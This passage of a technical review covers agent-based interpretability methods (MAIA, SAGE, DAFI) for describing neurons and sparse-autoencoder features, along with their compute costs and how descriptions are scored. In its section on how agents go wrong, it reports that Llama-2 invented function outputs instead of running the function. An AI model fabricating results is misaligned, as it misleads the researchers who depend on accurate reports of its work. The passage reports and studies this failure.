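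It is unclear from the published numbers whether the agents in the last two columns could also look up exemplars. But Rott Shaham and colleagues report that an agent with both tools did better on average than one with only exemplars or only generated images. They also observed that MAIA often started with the exemplars, although it didn't have to.

### Separating a dog from its background

In one of MAIA's applications, finding an activating input was easy. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background. They changed the pairings in the test pictures, and the classifier's accuracy was only 73.1% because it had partly learned to recognise the backgrounds.

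They then picked 50 informative neurons from the classifier's final layer and asked MAIA whether each one responded to a breed or to something that appeared with it. The pictures that activated a neuron most weren't enough to tell, because they contained both, like a photograph of a bird on a branch. MAIA typically generated images of all four breeds in different surroundings and compared the activations.

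The agent kept 22 of the 50 neurons. A new classifier that used only those neurons reached 83.7% accuracy, although it was trained on the same biased pictures. Choosing 22 neurons by a standard statistical method from the biased pictures gave 75.7%, and choosing them at random gave 70.5%. The statistical method reached 86.5% when it had 320 pictures with balanced backgrounds. By generating its own images, the agent got most of the benefit of a balanced dataset without having one.

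The conditions favoured MAIA in two ways. The dataset's pictures came from an earlier version of the image generator that MAIA used, so MAIA's test images looked much like the ones the network was trained on. The prompt also specified what kind of distinction to look for, though not which backgrounds went with which breeds. I still think this is the most convincing result for MAIA, because it depends on what the neurons do in a new situation, not on whether a description sounds right.

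### Correcting descriptions of SAE features

For language models, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, start from the ten texts that activate an SAE feature most on Neuronpedia. GPT-5 writes four descriptions based on these, and the prompt asks it to include at least one about what might *not* activate the feature. It then writes a test sentence for each description and receives the activation. There are four possible outcomes:

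- If the activation is as strong as the description predicts, the agent accepts the description.
- If the match is partial, it revises the description and tests it again.
- If the result contradicts the description, it keeps the description for now but tries a different sentence.
- If the description keeps failing, it drops it.

More than one description can survive, so a feature with two unrelated triggers can end up with a two-part description.

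Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested two boundary cases, "won't" and "don't", and the activation was zero for both. The feature responds to "can't". The two tests were enough to correct the description, which would have fitted the strongest exemplars even if all of them contained "can't".

Another feature's description mentioned locks and synchronisation in multithreaded programs. SAGE confirmed that the feature activates on such code in Python, C++ and Java, and found that it does not activate on "He turned the lock on the door." These results are consistent with the original description and rule out the word "lock" as the explanation.

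Han and colleagues scored the descriptions in two ways. *Generative accuracy* is the share of new sentences written from a description whose activation is at least half the highest among the original ten exemplars. *Predictive accuracy* is the correlation, on texts held back from the agent, between the true activations and those a language model predicts from the description. The last row averages over four layers in each of three models.

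| Features | Generative: Neuronpedia | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: Neuronpedia | Predictive: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b, layer 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| All 12 layers | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The descriptions became much better for writing activating sentences but only a little better for predicting activations on existing text. One possible reason can be seen in the "can't" feature. Someone who is given the broad description, negative contractions, and writes ten sentences will use "don't", "isn't" or "won't" in most of them, and those sentences won't activate the feature. But if the held-back texts are ones that activate the feature, most will contain "can't", so the broad description predicts their activations nearly as well as the narrow one.

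The larger gain also comes from a test that closely resembles SAGE's own loop, in which it writes a sentence and checks the activation. Generative accuracy also doesn't penalize descriptions that are too narrow. If the feature also responded to "cannot", a description limited to "can't" could still get a perfect score.

This comparison, unlike the one with MILAN, used the same language model and the same exemplars for both methods, so the gain probably comes from the testing. But Han and colleagues sampled only ten features per layer, so the jump from 0.12 to 0.67 is an average over just ten features. They also didn't run SAGE without exemplars, so the study doesn't show how well it would find activating texts by itself.

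In a separate test, starting with more descriptions raised predictive accuracy only slightly, from 0.648 with 5 descriptions to 0.664 with 10 and 0.667 with 15. Han and colleagues found that many of the extra descriptions were redundant. Revision seems to matter more when the initial descriptions are poor, as it did for Liu and colleagues' descriptions that began from isolated tokens.

### Checking a conclusion before stopping

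An agent that decides when to stop can easily stop too early. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, add a separate check. They study the output scores of classifiers and object detectors, not hidden units, and look for properties that a score depends on when it shouldn't. For example, they found that the detector YOLOv8 gives pedestrians higher scores when the picture includes a crosswalk.

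The agent, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first runs experiments much as MAIA does and reaches a conclusion, such as "the teddy-bear score is higher in educational settings". A separate copy of the language model then writes prompts for ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. If the two averages are too close, the agent is given all the results and starts another round of experiments. In the teddy-bear example, the highest scores came from pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so the agent turned to that explanation. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds, of a maximum ten.

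Li and colleagues tested this on 130 artificial models. Each combines an object detector with a second network that checks for some property and lowers the score if the property is missing. A bird detector, for instance, might give lower scores to birds that aren't on a beach.

The self-reflective agent's descriptions predicted the scores better than those from a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. They also did better than the best of ten independent MAIA-style runs. This is good evidence for adaptive choice, because trying ten times didn't help as much as using the results of a failed check.

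Part of the self-reflective agent's lead comes from how success was measured, though. The measure used ten images predicted to score high and ten predicted to score low, and the agent had to pass almost exactly the same check before stopping. When GPT-4 instead compared the descriptions with the true answers, the agent had a real but modest advantage. For models that depended strongly on the hidden property, GPT-4 preferred the agent's descriptions in 59% to 62% of cases, depending on the rival method.

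#### Two properties at once

Ten more models depended on two properties. In five, a high score required both properties, for example that a bench be wooden and on a beach. In the other five, either property was enough. The self-reflective agent found both properties in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, while the MAIA-style agent never found both.

With five models in each group, this is only four successes against one, but the way the check works explains the pattern well. Suppose the agent has concluded that the model responds to a bench only if it is wooden. If the model also requires a beach, most of the ten pictures of wooden benches will score low. The check then fails, and the agent can see that the few high-scoring pictures show a beach.

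If either property is enough, all ten wooden benches score high. The agent can discover this only from the other ten pictures, and only if one of them shows something like a metal bench on a beach. Suppose that picture scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0.1. The average is 0.18, still far below 0.9, so the agent stops with an incomplete answer. Checking each unexpected score instead of the average would catch this case, but only if the set includes such a picture.

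Li and colleagues suggest a tree-shaped search that requires the agent to look for further properties. Looking for counterexamples among dataset images instead, as in Angluin's scheme, might take less compute.

### Finding features from prompts

The agents described so far start with a unit and look for inputs. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* (ICML 2026) combines this with a search from inputs to features. In one loop, an agent proposes competing descriptions of a feature and tests them with controlled prompts. In the other, an agent writes sets of prompts and links each prompt to those with the most similar model activations. It then looks for features that separate the groups statistically and whose activating prompts have a coherent meaning.

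For example, a set of prompts about one language can show which of thousands of features respond to it. The agents found language-specific and safety-relevant features in Gemma 2 models and in weight-sparse transformers, which are language models with most of their connections removed. The study also reports that the agents wrote better descriptions than a language model does in a single attempt.

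Features found in this way still need careful tests, as Ma and colleagues' supposed reasoning features did.

### How agents go wrong

Some agents fail whatever inputs they choose, because they don't run the function on them. Llama-2, a weaker model that Schwettmann and colleagues also tested, often made up the outputs. In one case it reported an output of 0.8 for "dog" from a function that responds to journalism, and concluded that the function responds to physical objects.

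GPT-4 ran its tests but sometimes misread the results. One numerical function falls steeply from 9.7 to 0.7 around $x=5.7$. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, an excellent set of inputs, and got outputs of 8.05 at $x=5$ and 3.81 at $x=6$. It then reported that the fall happens between −6 and 0. A program that compared this description with the results GPT-4 already had would have found the mistake.

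#### Confirmation bias

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA sometimes gave too much weight to one striking result. In one run, it generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more than any exemplar. It then stopped and gave a description specific to that image, without testing whether something more general explained both the scene and the exemplars.

To limit bias from its own earlier guesses, MAIA can ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, with no knowledge of the earlier experiments, to describe what the images have in common. SAGE's parallel descriptions and Li and colleagues' separate check have a similar purpose. These measures help with that bias, but they help less with assumptions that every copy of the model shares from its training.

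Li and colleagues' artificial models include some with unusual preferences, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores when a man wears the apron. The agent described these less accurately than models with the more familiar preference, which the researchers think is likely due to the language model's expectations. The descriptions did improve over successive rounds. This makes sense because if the agent wrongly guesses that the detector prefers women in aprons, the scores for the test pictures will clearly contradict its predictions.

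#### Small samples

Two images generated from the same prompt can differ in many ways. Suppose a property has no effect on a unit, and an agent compares three pairs of images with and without it. The chance that the image with the property has the higher activation in all three pairs is 12.5%. If the agent tests five such properties, the chance that at least one gives this result is about 49%.

This is a particular risk for agents because they usually run small experiments. *AnyBottle (2026)* uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts and tells it to prefer one to three prompts or edits at a time, with a limit of 25 rounds. That allows up to 75 images, which is plenty as long as the agent uses them to repeat its important comparisons rather than trying something new every time. The instructions for Li and colleagues' agent include an example that generates five images from one prompt and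 averages the scores.

#### Faulty images

An agent may also not get the picture it asked for. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that their editing tool had trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and with instructions about an object's position. The image generator sometimes gave a property to the wrong object. For example, a prompt for a red car beside a blue house might produce a blue car.

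A failed edit is worse than a missing result because it looks like evidence. If the agent asks the tool to remove a branch and the tool leaves it there, the activation stays the same and the agent may conclude that the branch doesn't matter. If half the edits in an experiment fail this way, the average measured effect will be half its true size.

Rott Shaham and colleagues told MAIA to ask for replacements instead of removals, for example "replace the bow tie with a plain shirt". This reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Results with DALL-E 3 suggest that a better image generator also helps. The agent can check each picture by having another model describe it before using the result, although that model can make mistakes too. This problem largely disappears with text, because a sentence contains exactly the words the agent wrote.

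## What each approach costs on the same features

An agent usually tests one unit at a time, while a single pass over a dataset collects evidence about every unit in the network. The experiment by Liu and colleagues, on 100 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, seems to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 that compares the two sources of evidence on quality and cost for the same features. An agent called DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation) started from dataset examples in one condition and from chosen inputs in the other, then revised its descriptions the same way in both.

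### Testing every token in the vocabulary

The dataset examples came from Neuronpedia, which had run 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each from the Pile through the model. The chosen inputs came from *short-context token probing*. The researchers left six special tokens out of Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary of 256,000, placed each of the others directly after the marker that opens every text, and recorded the activations on these two-token inputs.

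The vocabulary scan tests every token, so nobody has to guess what the feature responds to. The corpus has about 18 times as many tokens as the vocabulary, but it repeats common ones and may lack rare ones. For example, a token that makes up 1 in 10 million tokens of text has only a 38% chance of appearing in the corpus. However, the scan shows only how the feature responds to a token with no text before it, while the corpus shows tokens after up to 127 others.

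### How the agent revises a description

DAFI writes three descriptions of each feature, covering what activates it, what it promotes in the model's output, and how the two are connected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent's language model, scores all three descriptions and revises those that fail, for up to ten rounds.

The *input score* for the first description is the harmonic mean of the success rates on activating prompts and on boundary inputs. A prompt counts as activating the feature if the activation exceeds a threshold, which the system recalculates for each description.

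If too few of the prompts written to activate the feature succeed, the agent narrows the description to the tokens it has seen working. If too many boundary inputs activate the feature, it adds exclusions and writes harder boundary inputs. It can also run another scan with different words around the candidate token. For one feature, the first description mixed the idea of adding with a broader group of words related to "supplement". After five rounds, the description covered words like "append" and "bolt on" and excluded "extra", and the input score was 100%.

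### How good the descriptions were

The table gives the average success rates and input scores, in per cent, before and after revision.

| Initial evidence | Activating prompts | Boundary inputs | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset examples, before | 83.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 |
| Dataset examples, after | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| Vocabulary scan, before | 68.2 | 77.8 | 72.7 |
| Vocabulary scan, after | 84.8 | 92.6 | 88.5 |

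The 2.9-point gap that remains after revision comes entirely from the activating prompts. This makes sense because a token that activates a feature at the very start of a text may not activate it in an ordinary sentence, and the scan doesn't show whether it will.

The vocabulary scan ended 1.4 points ahead on boundary inputs, but this is probably chance. The published percentages are consistent with five prompts of each kind per feature, or 500 of each kind in total, so the lead would be seven prompts. The scores after revision are probably also somewhat too high for both sources, because the agent chooses the best round partly by its boundary score, which a lucky set of prompts can raise.

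### Counting token positions

Liu and colleagues measure the processing each approach needs in *token positions*, the total length of the texts that Gemma processes to collect activations. The corpus pass has 36,864 × 128 = 4,718,592 positions, and the vocabulary scan has 255,994 × 2 = 511,988. Neither total depends on how many features a researcher wants to describe.

Only the number of later scans, which the agent requests for a particular feature, grows with the number of features. For the 100 features, these scans totaled 8,274,156 positions, or about 82,742 per feature. The total for $n$ features is therefore about $511{,}988+82{,}742\,n$ positions.

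| Features | Corpus pass (million positions) | Probing (million positions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.72 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 4.72 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 4.72 | 4.65 |
| 100 | 4.72 | 8.79 |
| 16,000 | 4.72 | 1,324 |

Probing takes 87.4% fewer positions than the corpus for one feature and 86.2% more for 100. The costs are equal when

$$n=\frac{4{,}718{,}592-511{,}988}{82{,}742}\approx 50.8,$$

so probing is cheaper for up to 50 features and the corpus is cheaper from 51 on.

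This break-even point depends heavily on the size of the corpus. It would be about 115 features with the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, and about 6,000 with the 500 million that Thompson and colleagues searched. Searching a larger corpus would take more work, but it would also find rarer triggers and so provide better evidence.

#### Five expensive features

The average of 82,742 positions comes from five of the 100 features, which took about 1.65 million positions each. For the other 95, the agent requested no further scans, so a researcher could study any number of features like these with only the vocabulary scan. Three features that need further scans, together with the vocabulary scan, take more positions than the whole corpus pass. The break-even point is 51 features because a researcher should expect two or three of that kind among them.

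All five features that took a lot of work to probe came from layer 18. If the 100 features were split equally among the five layers studied, as in the researchers' other samples, these five were a quarter of the features from layer 18. The break-even point in that layer would then be about ten features, while in the other layers probing would always take less work than dataset sampling. Five features are too few for a reliable estimate, but the break-even point is likely to vary a lot.

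Nearly all of the extra computation came from 23 scans that tried either the whole vocabulary or a large random part of it. In six other scans, the agent tested 71 candidates it had picked itself, which took only 270 positions in total. Testing a revised description takes only 600 positions, with ten sentences of 20 tokens in each of three rounds. The extra computation therefore went mostly to searching for tokens and contexts that activate the feature, and almost none went to deciding between descriptions.

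Most of the improvement didn't require more searching. Among descriptions that began from the vocabulary scan, the success rate on activating prompts rose by 16.6 points. The five features out of 100 that involved more searching can account for at most five of those points. The rest came from features for which the agent only rewrote the description and tested new sentences.

### Sharing inputs between features

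A fixed list of chosen inputs, like a corpus, has to be run only once, whether for one feature or for all 16,000 in a dictionary. Adaptive inputs require new runs for each feature, because the agent picks them for one feature and usually ignores their effect on the rest. XDream, which used 10,000 new images for each unit, is an extreme case.

Adaptive scans could also be useful for other features. Each scan activates every feature that responds to it, but DAFI recorded only the activations of the feature the agent was studying. Liu and colleagues propose a shared service that would record the activations of all the features under study on every scan. This would save money if several features need the same context. It would help less with test sentences, which the agent writes to settle a question about one feature.

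A researcher could also fix more contexts in advance. The compute needed for the corpus pass would be enough to test every token on its own and after each of five different words. These six scans could be used for every feature in the dictionary, but they wouldn't help with a feature that needs a full paragraph of context.

Scans also repeat a lot of work. Since later tokens don't affect earlier ones in Gemma, the opening marker gives the same result in all 255,994 inputs. A program that stored this result would only have to process the candidate token each time. The experiment used 2,391,035 inputs in total, so at one new position per input, probing for all 100 features would take about half as many positions as the corpus pass, and the break-even point would rise to about 209 features. This calculation leaves out any words that a template places after the candidate.

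When a researcher starts with a concept instead of a feature, a single input can serve an enormous dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe this as their main way of finding features of interest in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In a dictionary of about 34 million features, those most active on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge" included:

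- one for the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- one for the word "bridge" in several languages
- one for phrases containing "Golden Gate"
- one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

The prompt was enough to find all five features at once but not to distinguish them, because it fits all of these descriptions. The researchers relied on automatically written labels to see what each feature might represent.

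DAFI's agent also saves successful revisions as notes to use on later features. After it had worked on 120 features, the share of 50 other features on which all three descriptions passed rose from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.00 to 2.42. On a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, the notes reduced the agent's use of language-model tokens by 14.5%. So even adaptive work takes somewhat less computation per feature as the number of features grows.

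### What each source missed

For one feature in layer 18, Neuronpedia has 45 examples, most centred on the English word "the". None of these examples contains any of the 22 tokens that activated the feature in the vocabulary scan. Those tokens included "InThe" and the Italian words "nei", "nella" and "nel", which all mean "in the". The scan also found related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. The Italian words may occur in the corpus, but a researcher who saw only the 45 examples would have no reason to think of them.

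The agent's most specific description, Italian words like "nel" and "nella", succeeded on every activating prompt and every boundary input. But it leaves out the English examples from the corpus and "InThe", which activated the feature nearly twice as strongly as the best Italian word. The input score would reveal this omission only if a boundary input contained one of the missing words.

The vocabulary scan found nothing for another feature in the same layer, which stayed at zero for all 255,994 tokens. The agent then put "Despite" before each candidate token. Four tokens in a random sample of 50,000 activated the feature, and a scan of the full vocabulary found 39, including "soundness", "flawless" and "manageable". The feature seems to respond to a positive description that the writer is about to qualify, as in "Despite flawless planning, …".

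A scan with no activations doesn't show which context to try next, so the idea of using "Despite" must have come from somewhere else. Once the agent had it, trying a random sample first was a sensible way to save work. A sample of 50,000 tokens would miss all 39 responsive tokens in the vocabulary only about once in 5,000 attempts, though if there were only one responsive token, it would miss it about 80% of the time.

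A third example is "endforeach", a PHP keyword that was among the two strongest tokens for a layer-6 feature in all six templates of an earlier test. It doesn't appear in Neuronpedia's examples for that feature. Tokens like this are rare in general web text, but a list of the whole vocabulary includes them automatically.

### The cost of the language model

The position counts don't include the agent's computation. When DAFI started from dataset examples, it used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature across all three descriptions. For 100 features, that is 75.8 million tokens, while the corpus pass and probing differ by only 4.1 million positions. Each agent token also takes more computation, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much larger than Gemma 2 2B. The choice of initial evidence therefore made little difference to the total computation in this experiment. It would matter more if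 a small agent were studying a very large model.

Token use and accuracy depend heavily on the agent's design. The SAGE agent used 796,000 tokens per feature and had an input score of 78.3%, compared with DAFI's 91.4%. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running on the same language model as DAFI, scored 94.0% on 25 features but used 13.3 million tokens per feature. With a restricted budget, it used 3.1 million and scored 84.0%.

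Some other studies report costs without comparing the two sources of evidence. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* measures what an agent adds to a description written in a single attempt from dataset examples. On 26 features, using GPT-4o mini, the single attempt took 727 tokens and 7 seconds, and the agent took 16,867 tokens and 176 seconds. The agent cost 34 times as much, but still only 0.6 cents per feature.

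The benefit of the extra tokens is less clear. In a larger test, the study ranked the first description together with up to four revisions. With GPT-4o mini, one of the revisions came top for 63.5% of 1,600 features, below the 80% expected by chance if all five descriptions were equally good. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 79.2%, almost exactly what chance would give. These results suggest that having several descriptions to choose from can help, but they don't show that a typical revision was better than the first attempt.

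Scoring feature descriptions can cost much more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $5 to describe 540 features and about $45 to score the descriptions. The cost also depends heavily on the language model. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates that describing all the features in one GPT-2 dictionary from dataset examples would cost about $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. These prices don't include running the network over the corpus.

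*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses a related kind of dictionary and finds an average of 5,190 active feature occurrences per prompt in Gemma 2 2B. Describing each one separately would cost about $122 at $0.0235 per feature, so the method selects at most 100. Even 100 is about twice the break-even point of 51, so a researcher who wants to explain a single prompt in detail may already be better off with a corpus.

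### Using output effects as a shortcut

Calculating a feature's effect on the output takes much less computation than running a corpus through the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing every neuron in Gemma 2 2B takes about $3.9\times10^{16}$ operations with a corpus of 25,000 passages. VocabProj, which multiplies each neuron's direction by the model's output matrix, takes $2.8\times10^{14}$, about 139 times fewer. Their formula for the corpus counts six operations per parameter for each token, the usual figure for training. Running the model forward takes only about two, which would reduce the ratio to about 46.

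Their figure for TokenChange, $9.9\times10^{13}$ operations, is harder to accept. TokenChange amplifies a neuron while the model processes 32 prompts of 32 tokens, and the figure covers only about eight passes over those prompts. Each neuron needs its own pass, because amplifying one neuron doesn't show what amplifying another would do. At 1,024 positions per neuron, TokenChange would take more compute than the corpus pass for more than 3,125 neurons.

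VocabProj still takes very little compute, but what a feature promotes is often a poor guide to what activates it. Among the 215 features for which DAFI had well-supported descriptions of both, the two meanings differed for 70.7%. They had a recognisable connection for 63.7% of the features and no evident connection for 7.0%. These proportions are rough, since two researchers who independently classified 40 features agreed on only 70% of them. One of the features responds to currency terms and promotes words such as "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". Someone who knew only its output effects would probably start by testing country names.

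## Scoring a description without favouring one method

Comparing the resources two approaches require is only useful if we can also tell which one produced the better description. Researchers mostly use three kinds of score for this. Each relies on different test inputs, so a description that does better on one score can do worse on another.

### Three ways to score a description

The oldest is *simulation*, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2. A language model, the *scorer*, reads the description and a text, and predicts the unit's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $c_i$ and the true activations $a_i$ over $n$ tokens:

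$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each set of values.

For example, the invented currency unit had activations of 9, 8, 7, 1 and 0 on its five sentences. With one value per sentence, the description "names of currencies" might give predictions of 10 for the first three and 0 for the others, which have a correlation of 0.98 with the activations. But "units of measurement" gives the same predictions and so gets the same score. No formula can separate the two descriptions unless the test includes a sentence like "The parcel weighed forty kilos."

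Simulation also takes a lot of computation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring one feature on 100 texts takes about 105,000 input tokens if the scorer predicts all the activations in a text at once, and 497,000 if it predicts them one by one. Only the second method works with commercial models that don't provide the probabilities of the prompt's tokens. Researchers have therefore tended to use few texts, typically half with very high activations and half chosen at random. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes simulation as part of a typical pipeline.

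For the second kind of score, the scorer picks out activating texts. Paulo and colleagues call this *detection* when the scorer judges whole texts and *fuzzing* when it judges marked tokens. For 100 texts, detection takes about 17,000 input tokens and fuzzing 19,600. The two methods can expose different mistakes. If a unit responds to "court" only in legal text, the description "the word 'court'" may score well on fuzzing, because it identifies the right token, but worse on detection, because it also fits texts about tennis.

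To check these scores, people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 texts, on a scale from 1 to 4. Fuzzing agreed best with their ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Scoring by the similarity between the description and the text takes less compute, but its correlation was only 0.32.

In the third kind, a model generates new inputs from the description and the researcher measures whether they activate the unit. *CoSy*, a method from 2024, uses an image generator to do this for image networks. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) lists two measures that CoSy uses. The *mean activation difference* is the unit's average activation on inputs that fit the description minus its average on inputs that don't. The other is a form of *AUC*, the probability that an input that fits the description activates the unit more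 than one that doesn't.

For text, researchers can count how many of the generated sentences activate the unit, as SAGE's generative accuracy and half of DAFI's input score do. This can clearly expose an error in the description. For example, the Dart feature in *SAEExplainer* responded strongly to texts written from the corrected description but not to those written from the original.

### How the test inputs decide the winner

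Suppose a unit responds to texts about tennis, and three methods describe it as "sport", "the Wimbledon tennis tournament" and "tennis". In this invented example, 1% of the texts that don't activate the unit are about sport, and 10% of the texts that do are about Wimbledon. When a language model writes ten sentences about sport, two are about tennis.

| Description | Corpus test | Generated test |
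|---|---|---|
| Sport | 99.5% | 20% |
| Wimbledon | 55% | 100% |
| Tennis | 100% | 100% |

The corpus test uses equal numbers of activating and random inactive texts. "Sport" fits all the activating texts and 1% of the inactive ones, so it is right on 99.5% of the texts. "Wimbledon" fits none of the inactive texts but only 10% of the activating ones. In the generated test, every sentence about Wimbledon activates the unit, but only a fifth of the sentences about sport do. A researcher who had only the first two descriptions could make either one score higher by choosing the test.

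An overly broad description can score well on the corpus test because random inactive texts rarely fit it. The corpus test also favours descriptions of common cases, since a trigger that accounts for 1% of the activating texts affects at most 1% of the activating half of the test. The generated test uses only inputs that fit the description, so a description can score well even if it is too narrow. If the description is "Wimbledon", for example, the test won't include a text about the Australian Open, even if that text activates the unit.

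This matters for comparing methods because an agent like SAGE revises its descriptions using the same kind of input as a generated test. That may partly explain its larger gain on generative accuracy, but the original descriptions may also have been too broad, in which case they deserved lower scores on a generated test.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect directly. Researchers could revise one set of descriptions using generated sentences and another using corpus texts, then score both sets on both kinds of text. If each set did best on the kind of text used to revise it, the tests would be favouring the method they resemble.

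### What a balanced test hides

A corpus test can also overstate how often a description would be right in use. Suppose the tennis unit is active on 1 text in 10,000. On a balanced test with 100 activating and 100 inactive texts, the description "sport" matches all 100 activating texts and about one of the others, so about 99% of the texts it matches activate the unit. In a million texts from the corpus, it matches all 100 activating texts and about 10,000 others, so only about 1% of the texts it matches activate the unit.

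The share of activating inputs that fit a description is its *recall*, and the share of fitting inputs that activate the unit is its *precision*. If a unit is active on a share $p$ of inputs, and the description accepts a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}.$$

"Sport" has perfect recall but a precision of 1%. A description with perfect recall can match no more than about 1 in 10,000 of the inactive texts if its precision is to reach 50%. A test with 100 inactive texts can't measure a rate that small. There is a 37% chance that none of those texts is about sport, in which case "sport" gets a perfect score.

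At natural frequencies, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 2% for "sport" and 18% for "Wimbledon". This reverses their order on the balanced corpus test, even though all the texts come from the same corpus.

Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 inactive texts per feature, although they estimate that a feature activates on less than 0.01% of the relevant texts. Their test can still compare descriptions of the same feature with little compute, but it doesn't show how often the feature will be active on a text that fits its description.

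A researcher can measure precision directly by reading random texts until 100 of them fit the description, then checking how many of the 100 activate the unit. For "sport" this takes about 10,000 texts. Detection uses 170 tokens per text, so testing one description this way would take about 1.7 million tokens, compared with 34,000 for the balanced test. First discarding the texts least similar to the description would reduce the work but might remove some that fit.

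### Checking the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests that a good measure should pass. Both start with a unit and its best description, and label each input 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. The *missing labels test* changes a random half of the 1s to 0s, as if the description were too narrow. The *extra labels test* doubles the number of 1s by changing random 0s, as if the description were too broad. The score should fall in both cases.

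They applied this to 18 measures on units from eight settings in image and language models. For each measure, they counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also simulated units that match their descriptions perfectly. To pass, a measure had to detect the change for over 90% of units in every version of both tests. The table shows some results for real units.

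| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five measures passed: correlation on all inputs, F1, and three others that also account for both kinds of error. Asking people whether a unit's strongest exemplars fit its description measures only recall, so it never detected extra labels.

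Most failures come from units that are rarely active. If a description fits 1 input in 10,000, removing half of its labels changes the accuracy by only 0.00005. Correlation also fails when the test uses 25 top-activating inputs and 25 random ones, because the random inputs almost never include one with an extra label. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in the scores of GPT-4's neuron descriptions.

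Balanced accuracy gives active and inactive inputs equal weight, as detection does when it uses equal numbers of each. Detection with random inactive texts is therefore probably insensitive to extra labels, like balanced accuracy, which is another reason to use inactive texts that resemble the active ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that generated tests can only be scored with measures that favour narrow descriptions, because labels taken from the prompts are always incomplete. To find out what a description leaves out, the researcher has to add inputs from another source. Huang and colleagues, for example, searched a corpus for phrases that activated each neuron.

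Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly identical results when they repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories, such as "animal" in place of "dog". These changes may be closer than random ones to the mistakes real descriptions make.

They also compared the measures on units with known functions, such as the outputs of a classifier. They used each measure to score every pairing of a unit with a candidate description, then checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores get about 0, correlation on all inputs reached 0.88, F1 0.81, the mean activation difference 0.70, and correlation on top and random inputs 0.66. Rank correlation, which replaces each activation with its position in the ranking, reached only 0.09, because it depends largely on inputs that neither fit the description nor activate the unit.

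A good measure must pass these checks, but passing them is not enough. The missing labels test removes half the labels, while a rare trigger may account for only 1% of a unit's activations. A description that misses this trigger but is otherwise perfect has an F1 score of 99.5%. If that trigger is the reason for studying the unit, an average over ordinary inputs is the wrong measure.

### High scores for features of an untrained network

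A high score may also be weak evidence of what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions with random weights. As a control, they used a trained model but replaced each token's vector with new random numbers every time the token occurred, so that the same token had no consistent vector. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

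The control scored close to chance. The random models often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer networks.

A network with random weights still receives consistent information about which token it is processing, so an SAE can learn features that respond to particular words. In one untrained network, a feature responded to "papers" in texts about academic work, sandpaper and car documents. "The word 'papers'" would be an accurate description of this feature and deserve a high score, but the score would not show that the network had learned anything.

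Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate the two kinds of network. If $q_v$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its strongest examples, the entropy

$$H=-\sum_v q_v\log_2 q_v$$

shows how widely the feature's activation is spread. It is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both widely spread activations and accurate descriptions. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower, and features with more widely spread activations tended to have worse descriptions.

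Single-token features are easy to describe from dataset exemplars and easy to find by scanning the vocabulary. If they make up most of a sample, dataset sampling and chosen inputs will both look good, and the difference between them will look small. Researchers comparing the two methods should therefore report results for these features separately from results for features that respond to many different tokens.

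### Descriptions that fit several features

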